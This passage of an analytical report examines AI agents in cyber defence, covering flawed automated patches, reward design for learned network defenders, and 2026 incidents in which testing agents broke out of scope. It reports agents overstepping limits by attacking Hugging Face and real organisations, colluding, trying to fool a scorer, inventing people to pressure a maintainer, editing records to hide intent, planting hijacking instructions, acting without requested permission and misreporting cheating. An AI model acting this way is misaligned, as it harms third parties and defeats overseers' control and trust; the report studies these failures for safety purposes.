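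A patch can also remove the flaw completely and break something else. One planted flaw was in Apache Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive may contain symbolic links, which point to other files or folders. An attacker can make a link point outside the folder where the user is unpacking the archive and use it to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. The library should refuse links that lead outside that folder. One patch instead rewrote relative links as absolute ones. Suppose Anna unpacks an archive in `/home/anna/project` containing a link called `latest` that points to the folder `v2` beside it. After the patch, the link points to `/home/anna/project/v2`. It works until Anna moves the project or sends it to a colleague, and then it points to a folder that isn't there. The patch stops the attack and passes the tests, but it makes the library change users'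 files without their permission.

Systems in the contest did better than the two laboratory agents, though they faced a different mix of flaws. Team Atlanta had 16 percent of its counted patches rejected and Trail of Bits had 21 percent, which Zhang and colleagues treat as their rates of semantic error. These rates may include a few cruder failures, because patches that didn't compile also counted as inaccurate. Shellphish had no patches rejected, but it submitted only 11 and filtered them strictly. The more accurate systems tended to use extra checks, such as replaying several proofs of the same flaw, fuzzing the program again after the repair, or asking a model to criticize the patch. Nobody has measured how much each check helped.

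### Newer models

The models have improved since then. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta tested ten combinations of coding agent and model that were current in February 2026 on the same 63 flaws, and reviewed all 630 results by hand. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 flaws, compared with Claude Code's 33 a year earlier. But about 20 percent of their patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong, as were about 40 percent of the weakest combination's.

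The team sorted the 145 semantically incorrect patches by fault, giving some more than one label. Fifty-five altered or broke a function of the program, 38 treated a symptom, and 28 added a safety check that was too weak. In one Wireshark flaw, the program trusted the length stated in a data packet, which an attacker can falsify. Many of the agents wrote repairs that relied on the same false length.

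Having another model choose among several patches helped. With three candidates, the chosen patches were on average at least as good as the best single agent's, and adding more candidates helped little. But if all three agents assume the packet's length is accurate, the model choosing among their patches has no correct one to pick.

Models released since February probably make fewer of these errors, but any claim that they do should rest on human review, or at least on more than replaying the crash. In the benchmark Vaughan describes, counting a flaw as repaired once the crash stopped inflated the agents' success rates by a factor of 1.83.

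### Tests as a stand-in for intent

A program's maintainers want it to behave properly on every input, including ones they have never thought about, but a test suite checks only some inputs. Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025) describes the goal as a patch that addresses the root cause and breaks no functional tests. Automatic checks can directly confirm that no functional tests break, but they can only look for signs that the patch addresses the root cause. In the 2026 experiment, an agent whose patch failed a check received the error message and could try again, so it worked toward passing the checks.

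Some of the wrong patches look like plain mistakes, such as trusting the packet's length because the agent didn't know where the number came from. Others, such as the limit on the endless loop, look more like the work of an agent that aimed to pass the tests. The patch alone isn't enough to tell which happened. Neither study reports any sign that an agent left a flaw on purpose, and ordinary limits of knowledge and reasoning seem enough to explain the errors.

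This makes it harder to detect a deceptive agent by testing its repairs. Such an agent could keep a way into the program by repairing only one of the ten paths to the dangling pointer. Its patch would pass the tests, and a reviewer who noticed the flaw would take it for an honest mistake, as long as a fifth of honest patches are wrong in the same way.

The errors also accumulate. If each patch has an 80 percent chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that ten patches are all correct is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 percent. A company that let an agent install every patch that passed the tests would almost certainly install some bad ones within a few weeks. Many of those would still make the company safer, since fixing one path in ten is better than fixing none. The worst cases are when the company believes a flaw is gone and stops watching for attacks on it.

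Human review is slow but practical. Zhang and colleagues paid about $120 for Claude Code's work and needed one person-week to check it. In a 40-hour week, that is about 45 minutes for each of the 53 flaws. At that rate, reviewing the ten thousand serious flaws from Project Glasswing would take 7,500 hours, or roughly four people working for a year. The actual time would be longer, because each reviewer has to know the program. But repairs made before an attack can usually wait 45 minutes for review, so the contest gives little reason to let an agent install them unreviewed.

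The 20 percent figure doesn't measure how often an agent would err when defending a network during an attack. The contest had no intruder who adapted to the systems' moves, and no system had authority over a network that people were using. An agent deciding whether to disconnect a server has a different task and might do it better or worse, but it would probably have fewer ways to check its work. A repair agent can compile its patch, replay the crash, run the tests and start over if they fail, but nobody can rerun a real intrusion to see whether disconnecting a different server would have been better. If a fifth of the patches that pass are wrong even with unusually good tests, then tests give little reason to trust an agent's judgment during an attack, when hardly any tests are available.

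### The systems after the contest

All seven teams published their systems' code. According to DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), each team could then earn up to $200,000 more by getting its technology into software that critical infrastructure depends on. Trail of Bits released a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop. Team Atlanta gave $2 million, half of its prize for winning the final, to a Georgia Tech laboratory, partly to keep Atlantis searching open-source projects for flaws.

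*OSS-CRS* (Chin, 2026) reports that even after their code was published, the systems were largely unusable outside their original teams because they depended on particular cloud services and their parts were hard to separate. OSS-CRS is a common framework meant to solve this by letting people combine components from different systems and limit what they spend. Its developers moved Atlantis to the framework and ran it on eight projects, where it found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity.

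The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, took over hosting the framework in April 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). It now also hosts FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed team's system. OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) reports that teams have found bugs in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, a widely used printing system. FuzzingBrain alone has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, according to daily.dev's *AIxCC challenge impact on open source security*.

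The developers of these tools still want people to read the patches. According to daily.dev's *Welcoming OSS-CRS to OpenSSF*, a summary of the April announcement, this is because the patches can be semantically incorrect.

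## Setting the objective of a learning defender

A defender trained by reinforcement learning has a reward instead of a test suite. The reward is a formula that assigns points to what happens on the simulated network, and the defender learns to earn as many as it can. It learns only from the points, not from what the designers intended, so if the formula leaves out something people care about, the defender has no incentive to take it into account.

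Much of this research uses CybORG, the simulator for a series of public contests called the CAGE challenges. The organizers want each challenge to be more complex and realistic than the last, according to the CAGE Challenge (2024) website.

### What the defender observes, does and earns

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes Challenge 2, in which one defender protects a factory's 13 machines. The machines are on three connected networks: one of five staff computers, one of servers, and an operational network whose main server keeps the factory running. The attacker, a scripted program, starts with full control of one staff computer, and the defender can't evict it from there. The attacker has to get through the second network to reach the operational server and disrupt it.

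At every step the defender receives 52 bits, four for each machine. Two of the four indicate whether the attacker has scanned or broken into the machine, and the other two indicate how much access it has. The defender then chooses one of 145 actions, which are mostly the following few applied to different machines:

- Monitor checks the whole network, and analyze examines one machine closely.
- Remove deletes the attacker's program, but only if the attacker doesn't yet have full control of the machine.
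- Restore returns a machine to a clean state. It works even against full control, but it interrupts whoever is using the machine.
- Decoy sets up a fake service. An attempt to break in through it fails and gives the attacker away.
- Sleep does nothing.

Challenge 4, from 2024, has five defenders working as a team. They can also block traffic between parts of the network, and their actions may interrupt the work of simulated staff.

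The reward in Challenge 2 for each step is

$$R = -0.1\,(H - 1) - S - B - 10\,I,$$

where $H$ is the number of ordinary computers the attacker fully controls, $S$ is the number of servers it fully controls, $B$ is 1 if the defender restored a machine, and $I$ is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The formula subtracts one from $H$ because of the computer that the attacker can't lose. If the attacker holds three computers and one server, and the defender restores a machine, the step costs $0.2 + 1 + 1 = 2.2$ points. A perfect score is zero.

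The defender is a neural network that gives each action a probability. In the usual training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), it plays tens of thousands of short games. The training program makes an action more likely in similar situations if it led to more points than the network predicted, and less likely if it led to fewer. Each adjustment is small, so that one lucky game doesn't ruin what the network has learned. Developers normally freeze the network after training, so it doesn't keep learning during a real attack.

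Training does produce competent play. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) lists the organizers' baselines, including a defender that acts at random. That defender lost about 727 points in 100 steps against B-line, an attacker that knows the layout and heads straight for the operational server. A simple PPO defender lost about 30, and the contest's winner lost about 14.

### A reward that makes the defender deny service

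Suppose a company's engineers keep the CAGE penalties for machines under an attacker's control but charge nothing for restoring. This seems reasonable, since they want intruders gone. Let $p$ be the probability that an intruder controls a machine, $c$ the penalty per step, $n$ the number of steps the intruder would stay if the defender did nothing, and $r$ the charge for restoring. Looking only at that machine, restoring earns points on average when

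$$p\,c\,n > r.$$

The table shows how suspicious the defender has to be before it restores a machine, if the intruder would otherwise stay for 20 steps.

| Charge for restoring | Server ($c = 1$) | Staff computer ($c = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any suspicion at all | Any suspicion at all |
| 1 | Above 5 percent | Above 50 percent |
| 10 | Above 50 percent | Never |

If the objective includes no penalty for restoring a machine, a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that the machine is compromised is enough for the defender to restore it. On a real network there is always that much suspicion, so the defender would restore one machine after another for as long as it ran. No intruder could get settled, but the staff couldn't work either, so the defender would disrupt the network as an attacker would.

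The published penalty of one point makes this less attractive, but the defender now restores a staff computer only if an intruder is more likely than not to be there. In the last ten steps of a game, it gains nothing by restoring a staff computer even when it is certain an intruder is there. An ideal learner would also consider the risk that the intruder moves on to a server, but that loss may come many steps later, which makes the connection harder to learn. Raising the penalty to ten points makes the defender tolerate a 40 percent chance of an intruder on a server. No single penalty is right for every situation, because restoring a payroll server might cause almost no disruption on most nights and a great deal the night before payday.

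Yawning Titan, another simulator, lets the defender isolate machines. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) summarizes a reward published with it. The defender loses 10 points for isolating a machine, loses nothing more for leaving it isolated, and earns half a point for doing nothing. It loses points for machines under the attacker's control only once they make up more than 30 percent of the network. The full formula has further terms, but under these alone, a defender that did nothing while an attacker held three machines out of ten would earn half a point per step. A defender that had isolated a machine would have no reason to reconnect it.

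### Experiments with different rewards

Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks had already tested how sensitive trained defenders are to the numbers in the formula. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023), they took the winning design from Challenge 2, trained it 15 times with each of several rewards, and scored all the results by the original rules.

One of their changes was to divide every penalty by ten, which leaves the best strategy the same. This didn't matter against B-line, but against Meander, an attacker that explores each part of the network thoroughly before moving on, the average loss over 100 steps rose from 17 points to 44. Multiplying every penalty by ten did no harm. So the defender can turn out badly even when the objective hasn't changed, because the size of the numbers affects how well the training method works.

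The researchers also tried giving the defender points whenever it would otherwise have lost none. Scores hardly changed, and the defenders did not learn to avoid scanning machines where they might find an intruder. This is somewhat reassuring about the risk that a defender would switch off an alarm sensor to improve its score. But CybORG calculates penalties from what the attacker actually controls, so a defender gains nothing by not looking for intruders. A company that trained a defender on its own network would have to calculate the reward from alarms and logs, so the defender could improve its score by not looking.

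Even in a simulator, the reward can be wrong. According to *CybORG++* (2024), several of the defender's actions in Challenge 2 didn't work as intended, and only some kinds of break-in reliably triggered the penalty. When Bates and colleagues retrained the winning defender on a version with two other bugs fixed, its loss against B-line rose from about 14 points to 16. They suspect that some strategies from the earlier challenge had exploited bugs.

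The 2026 study compares detailed rewards with sparse ones, which give points only in a few clear situations. Bates and colleagues trained 25 defenders for each reward and setting, and counted the most machines the attacker controlled at any point in each step. The usual score misses an intrusion that the defender cleans up before the step ends. In Yawning Titan, across networks of 2 to 50 machines, the attacker held an average of 6.2 machines against defenders trained with the usual kind of detailed reward, and 2.0 against defenders trained with a sparse reward of plus one when every machine was safe and minus one when none was.

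The best defenders in Yawning Titan could also behave in extreme ways. When the attacker moved first in each step, defenders rewarded only for complete safety restored a machine in 100 steps out of 100. This was the optimal strategy because restoring carried no penalty and the simulation had no users to disturb. When the defender moved first, the same reward produced decoys in 99 steps out of 100 and almost no restoring. The order of moves in the simulator therefore determined whether this objective led to constant interruption or almost none.

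Differences were smaller in a faster version of Challenge 2, but the defenders behaved in quite different ways. The table gives averages per 100-step game against B-line.

| Reward during training | Restores | Restores of staff computers | Attacker's privileged access to servers in the middle network | Disruptions of the operational server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CAGE rules | 86 | 16 | 21.8 | 0.03 |
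| A point while the network is safe | 66 | 63 | 1.3 | 0.28 |
| The same, minus a point for each disruption | 75 | 63 | 2.7 | 2.56 |

Under the standard rules, the defender restored something in 86 steps out of 100, although it lost a point each time. It spent most of that effort on the servers, as the arithmetic above suggests. The attacker still gained privileged access to the operational server about eight times a game, but it almost never disrupted it. Under the sparse reward, the attacker stayed mostly among the staff computers, which Bates and colleagues consider better aligned with what defenders want. But it disrupted the operational server about nine times as often as under the standard rules, so a manager who cares mainly about keeping the factory running might well prefer those rules.

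Even more surprisingly, the last row shows nine times as many disruptions when a penalty for them was added, perhaps because the training had not explored enough. In the worst 5 percent of cases, the attacker also held more machines under both sparse rewards than under the standard rules (about three compared with two), so the study's general claim that sparse rewards carry less risk doesn't hold in this setting.

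### New attackers and new networks

Kiely and colleagues report that many of the best entries in Challenge 2 trained one policy for each known attacker and another to recognize which attacker they were facing. This worked well with two attackers, but a real intruder may resemble neither.

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, tested the two standard defenders from Challenge 4, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, against a hand-written attacker called Wrecker. Wrecker has the same actions as the usual attacker, but it gains full control of machines faster, returns to the ones it holds, and spends most of its time there disrupting services. KEEP's loss rose from 187 points to 1,116, and H-MARL's from 136 to 843.

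Part of this rise is due to Wrecker doing more damage, which would hurt any defender. But Rice and colleagues also added a simple rule that used perfect information about which machines the attacker held to direct the defenders to restore them. When the rule was applied only to defenders that weren't busy, it recovered roughly 60 to 70 percent of the extra loss. The defenders could therefore have made better choices, although no real defender would have perfect information.

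Moving to a new network can be harder than facing a new attacker. A policy built for 13 machines, with an input of exactly 52 bits, can't accept a fourteenth. KEEP avoids this by representing the network as a graph of machines and their connections, but its published training program uses only one layout. In a single training run, Rice and colleagues found that a defender trained on one layout was ahead at first but finished 70 points behind one trained on fresh layouts. Results also depend heavily on chance. Three runs of a repaired version of KEEP's training program, differing only in their random numbers, ended with losses between 190 and 317 points.

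The scores also depend on a penalty that the published reward tables for Challenge 4 omit. The simulator deducts a point for every restore order, including orders it discards because the defender is still busy with something else. This penalty accounts for 41 percent of KEEP's loss and 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL. Someone who picked between the two by score would mostly be picking the one that issues fewer restore orders, without knowing it.

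### Language models in the same network

A language model doesn't need a numerical reward, since people can describe the job in words. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) used language models to control Challenge 4's defenders. At each step, a model received a written summary of suspicious activity and replied with an action and a reason. The prompt described the model as a cybersecurity expert and never mentioned a game or a score.

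KEEP scored better than a team run by GPT-4o-mini, a small model of the time, and finished its runs about 104 times faster (45 seconds against 78 minutes). The comparison favors KEEP, which had trained on the scoring formula, while the language model wasn't told there was one. Each test also had only two games. Since current models are far stronger, the result is weak evidence of how they would do, though their speed would still matter.

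An objective written in words can be more ambiguous than a formula. When the prompt didn't define "remove", the model interpreted it as disconnecting a machine instead of deleting the attacker's program. A person reading the model's reasons could catch this mistake quickly, but if the defender acts on its own, nobody reads them in time. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) continues this work with defenders organized in levels, from planning to execution.

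### Opponents trained to exploit a defender

Wrecker was not designed to exploit any particular defender, but some Go programs have been trained to exploit one particular opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained only to beat KataGo, which plays better than any human. Such a program, called an adversarial policy, plays the same victim repeatedly, and training reinforces whatever makes that victim lose, even if the same play would fail against everyone else.

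These adversaries won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo by leading it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same trick worked on other superhuman programs that the adversaries had never played, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tried to repair the weakness. They trained the program on hand-built positions showing the attack, trained it repeatedly against new adversaries, and changed the design of its neural network. Some of these defenses stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same attack. Go should be an easy case for defense, because its rules never change and both players can see the whole board.

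Unlike the Go adversaries, network attackers can't practice against a company's defender thousands of times unnoticed, and each failure reveals something about them. But if a vendor sells the same defender to many customers, an attacker can buy or steal a copy and practice in private. The Go results suggest that even practice on a similar product might be enough.

An attacker may be able to keep a server down without breaking in. Suppose he learns that a defender restores the server whenever it estimates the chance of a compromise at more than 5 percent. He can send traffic that looks just suspicious enough to trigger a restore, which takes the server offline, and do it again all day each time the server comes back. He doesn't need the crafted text that can hijack a language model. Engineers could add a fixed rule that allows only three restores an hour, but the attacker might use up all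 three before his real attack. This exact attack is hypothetical, but it follows directly from how the reward is calculated, and high average scores in training wouldn't reveal it.

### What has changed since 2023

*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a roadmap for bringing such defenders from the laboratory into use. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Britain's Alan Turing Institute produced it jointly. CSET noted at the time that network defenders dealt with fewer variables and possibilities than the well-known programs for Go or video games, and that a practical system was still years away. CSET's *Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense* describes the agents as "still rudimentary" but the barriers as surmountable.

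Simulations have since become more detailed. Challenge 4 added teams of defenders, as well as staff who need the network. *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (2024), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes work on a more realistic training environment. Developers can also now use language models to build a defender without training one from scratch.

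Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose responses were learned through reinforcement learning. Companies do let software isolate or reinstall machines without human approval, but that software follows fixed rules. Bates and colleagues say it is still an open research problem to build simulators whose attackers adapt and do things nobody has seen before. Until someone solves it, a good score in simulation mainly shows that a defender can handle the attackers its developers thought of.

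### Which of these are alignment problems

The defender that restores machines all day is misaligned in the plainest sense, since it does what earns reward rather than what people want. Anyone who counts its restores will easily notice the problem, as long as they don't judge the defender by the same reward. Most of the other faults are more ordinary. Dividing the penalties by ten disrupted the training method without changing the objective, and the simulator's bugs were programming errors, although a bug in the reward can produce a wrong objective that nobody chose. Developers can find all of these faults by training several times, varying the attacker and the layout, and checking what the defender does.

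Testing a defender helps less when an opponent is looking for its weaknesses. Each test can reveal a flaw, but the Go programs had new ones after every repair. This is more a problem of reliability than of goals, because KataGo's objective was always to win. The difference may not matter much to a company under attack.

Someone has to decide how to weigh an hour without the payroll server against a one in ten chance of an intruder, and no test can settle that. If a human has to approve each action, they can decide when the alert arrives. A defender given authority in advance needs either a weighting that someone chose months earlier, without knowing the circumstances, or the ability to work out what its owners would want now. Working that out is alignment in the full sense, and the small defenders in CAGE don't attempt it.

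We also learn little from them about deception. A defender that reads only 52 bits couldn't tell a test from a real attack, so it could hardly save its bad behavior for the real one. A language-model agent reads far more, often including clues that someone is testing it.

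## Testing whether a capable agent stays within its authority

Models strong enough to defend a network by their own judgment could also attack one, and laboratories and governments mostly test them as attackers. In several of these tests in 2026, agents committed scope violations, meaning they acted outside the systems, targets or methods their instructions allowed. These cases are the best public evidence of how a capable defender might treat the limits on its authority. The evidence is seriously limited, though, because the testers had usually switched off some of the models' safeguards and told the agents to break into systems.

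### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specific flaw. The agents worked in a sandbox that was supposed to isolate them from the internet, OpenAI's other systems and each other. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work.

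Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack the model-hosting company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did the work at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The daily totals in Hugging Face's timeline add up to 17,613 actions, according to Dubach.

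Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve through the specified flaw. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without any break-in, but they had been told that other approaches would fail, and they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how it worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

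METR also found that the agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that they were exceeding their authority, and it saw none that concluded the attack was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for hours before the attack joined in.

A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and took no part in it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access because it considered this social engineering. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to report and didn't look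 for one.

The agents understood the limit and carried on anyway, which is the most worrying part of the case for anyone writing limits for a defender. One agent's stated reasons were that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

### How long it took to notice

OpenAI had several earlier chances to step in. In May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June on-call staff traced a monitoring tool's alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed a shared internal service, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several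 such signs or failed to act on them.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Three days later, without knowing who was responsible, it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's next alert, on 19 July, was about activity inside its own network. On 20 July, nine days after its agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems, OpenAI connected that activity to the attack.

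A faster defender might not have helped much. According to METR's reconstruction, an agent first read files on a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 on 11 July, and another first ran commands there at about 16:00. The files exposed credentials, so some damage was immediate. But an analyst who noticed the first step and needed 25 minutes to approve a response would have had more than eleven hours to prevent the second. At OpenAI, people had the alerts and misjudged them, so an automatic system would have helped much only if it had judged them better.

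Luck also helped contain the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, including the attack's most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended them. Activity had therefore fallen substantially before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool raised the alarm and people contained the attack. Afterwards, the company used its models for tasks such as searching its infrastructure for further weaknesses. Neither its report nor METR's makes clear whether Hugging Face used AI tools to stop the attack, so the case is not evidence that AI defenders can contain a similar attack.

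METR couldn't have covered the transcripts in six days without AI, and gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that METR thinks a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case an attacking agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the reviewing agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lying by the reviewing agents but isn't confident it would have noticed any.

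### Real targets in other tests

A similar incident occurred later that month at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to take over simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access to download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organizations.

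In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also tried to hijack other AI systems by planting instructions where it expected those systems to read and follow them. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

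Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). These rates are rough because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

The activity began on 25 July, but AISI had no monitoring that followed the agents as they worked. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour.

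OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were not. AISI says nobody had specifically told the agents not to exploit their internet access or use social engineering. Both accounts can be true if the prompt listed targets but not methods. Real grants of authority could easily have the same gap, because the person writing them may not think to forbid methods such as inventing colleagues.

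Other cases look more like mistaken identity. Irregular, a security company that tests models, accidentally gave OpenAI's models internet access during an exercise whose target was a fictional company. The models broke into a real website with the same name, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. An agent that mistakes a real company for a fictional one may have no harmful aim, but a defensive agent that similarly confuses two machines with similar names can still do a lot of damage.

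### Whether newer models behave better

In September AISI published a test of this behavior that runs entirely in simulation. It measures how often an agent carries out a supply-chain attack, putting harmful code into software that other people install, without being asked. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. As in July, the tests ran with the cyber classifiers switched off.

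OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. According to Astra's system card, the company's evaluations include a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Socket objects in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out less flattering results from independent testers, although the system card describes them. In those tests, Astra sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without getting it. A company that relied on such a model to ask before acting would not control its actions, even though it would have a record of the requests.

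The two sets of results may both be right, since ordinary coding rarely gives a model much reason to exceed its limits and a hard cyber task does. A defender under attack also faces a hard cyber task, so AISI's test is probably the better guide to how it would behave, even though the agents in that test were attacking.

Some of the increase from Sol to Astra may reflect greater skill rather than more attempts, though the target is harmed either way. The rate of completed attacks depends on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult cyber challenges, about 2.5 times as many as Sol's 34. In AISI's simulation, Astra completed out-of-scope attacks at 4.6 times Sol's rate. If each attempt there was also 2.5 times as likely to succeed, Astra must have tried about 1.8 times as often. This estimate is only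 a rough guide because the two tests differ so much.

OpenAI also found this problem in Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It shelved the model's public release, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A bad test result can therefore stop a release. GPT-6.2 Astra's takeovers of AISI's hardened network show its skill, but not whether it stays within its authorized scope any more reliably.

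AISI also tracks a milder violation it calls cheating, in which an agent gets the answer to a cyber task in a way the rules don't allow. The table's rates for that test come from The Decoder.

| AISI test | Model | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on simulated cyber tasks | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |
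| Unsanctioned action on the live internet, July | Mythos 5 | 21% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% |
| Simulated supply-chain attack, September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has three different violation rates, between 3 and 13 percent, because the tests count different things and offer different temptations. There is therefore no single rate that a buyer could apply to his own network. AISI also found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, so a company can't rely on a defensive agent's own account of what it did.

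### Bad goals, too much zeal or bad tests

People have explained these cases in three main ways, and the explanations have different consequences for an agent whose job is to defend.

The mildest explanation is that the tests were badly set up. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, said that in the British case it was AISI "who accidentally attacked other companies", and stressed that the safety filters were off (Willison, 2026). AISI accepts part of this. It names the open internet access and the lack of live monitoring as causes, and says that an error in some prompts led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its scope. OpenAI's preliminary experiments also support this explanation, since its models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1 percent of the original level when they ran with the tools and instructions that Codex customers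 get.

But in some of AISI's runs, the agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly, so bad setup doesn't explain everything. Irregular had also reported in March that agents built on publicly available models turned to offensive actions inside an organization, including disabling its security defenses. A defender's conditions are fairly similar to those of a test, since company networks are full of outdated lists and forgotten connections. Defensive work can also require switching off the classifiers, because it looks so much like an attack. When the classifiers got in the way of METR's investigation, OpenAI had to give METR a version of Sol without them.

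A second explanation is that the agents were so eager to finish what they had been told to do that they didn't stop at the boundary. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and its figures are consistent with this explanation. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly fifty times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents with larger budgets for reasoning were also more likely to take part.

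Zeal would affect a defender at least as much. In CAGE Challenge 2, the defender could never evict the attacker from one staff computer. A small trained policy keeps choosing among its 145 actions, but a persistent language-model agent might look for something else to try. Suppose the defender can't get an intruder out of a company's network, and the intruder is working through a server he has hijacked from a dental clinic. The defender breaks into the clinic's server and wipes it. This serves the goal it was given, but it is also an attack on the clinic. Engineers can correct a test that sets an impossible task by mistake, but in a real defense the attacker is trying to make the task impossible.

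The third explanation is that the models had learned bad goals. OpenAI calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and its technical report traces some of the behavior to training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original and copied it, and the training program rewarded it for a correct answer. Such out-of-bounds probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model. This is a wrong objective in the terms used earlier, because the training rewarded the result regardless of how the agent got it.

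Zeal for an assigned task also doesn't explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information that could help only other agents. One OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain settings, so this behavior may be a useful habit that generalized badly. One of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" in a piece for Planned Obsolescence. There is much less evidence that the agents had a hidden long-term plan. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to evade people at OpenAI, though it relied on Sol to search for them.

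A model with a badly learned goal would keep that goal in any job. In defense, the goal might lead it to tamper with its own record of the night's events.

These explanations are largely compatible. The tests contained an obstacle, the agents kept trying to get past it, and training had made forbidden routes more attractive. Better tests would remove only the obstacle. According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced such behavior and whether the agents would have done something worse. METR's own inquiry covered neither question, and the public has only OpenAI's account of the first.

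### When a model can tell that it is being tested

The evidence so far is of bad behavior. Good behavior in a test is harder to interpret, because a model that recognizes the test may behave differently outside it.

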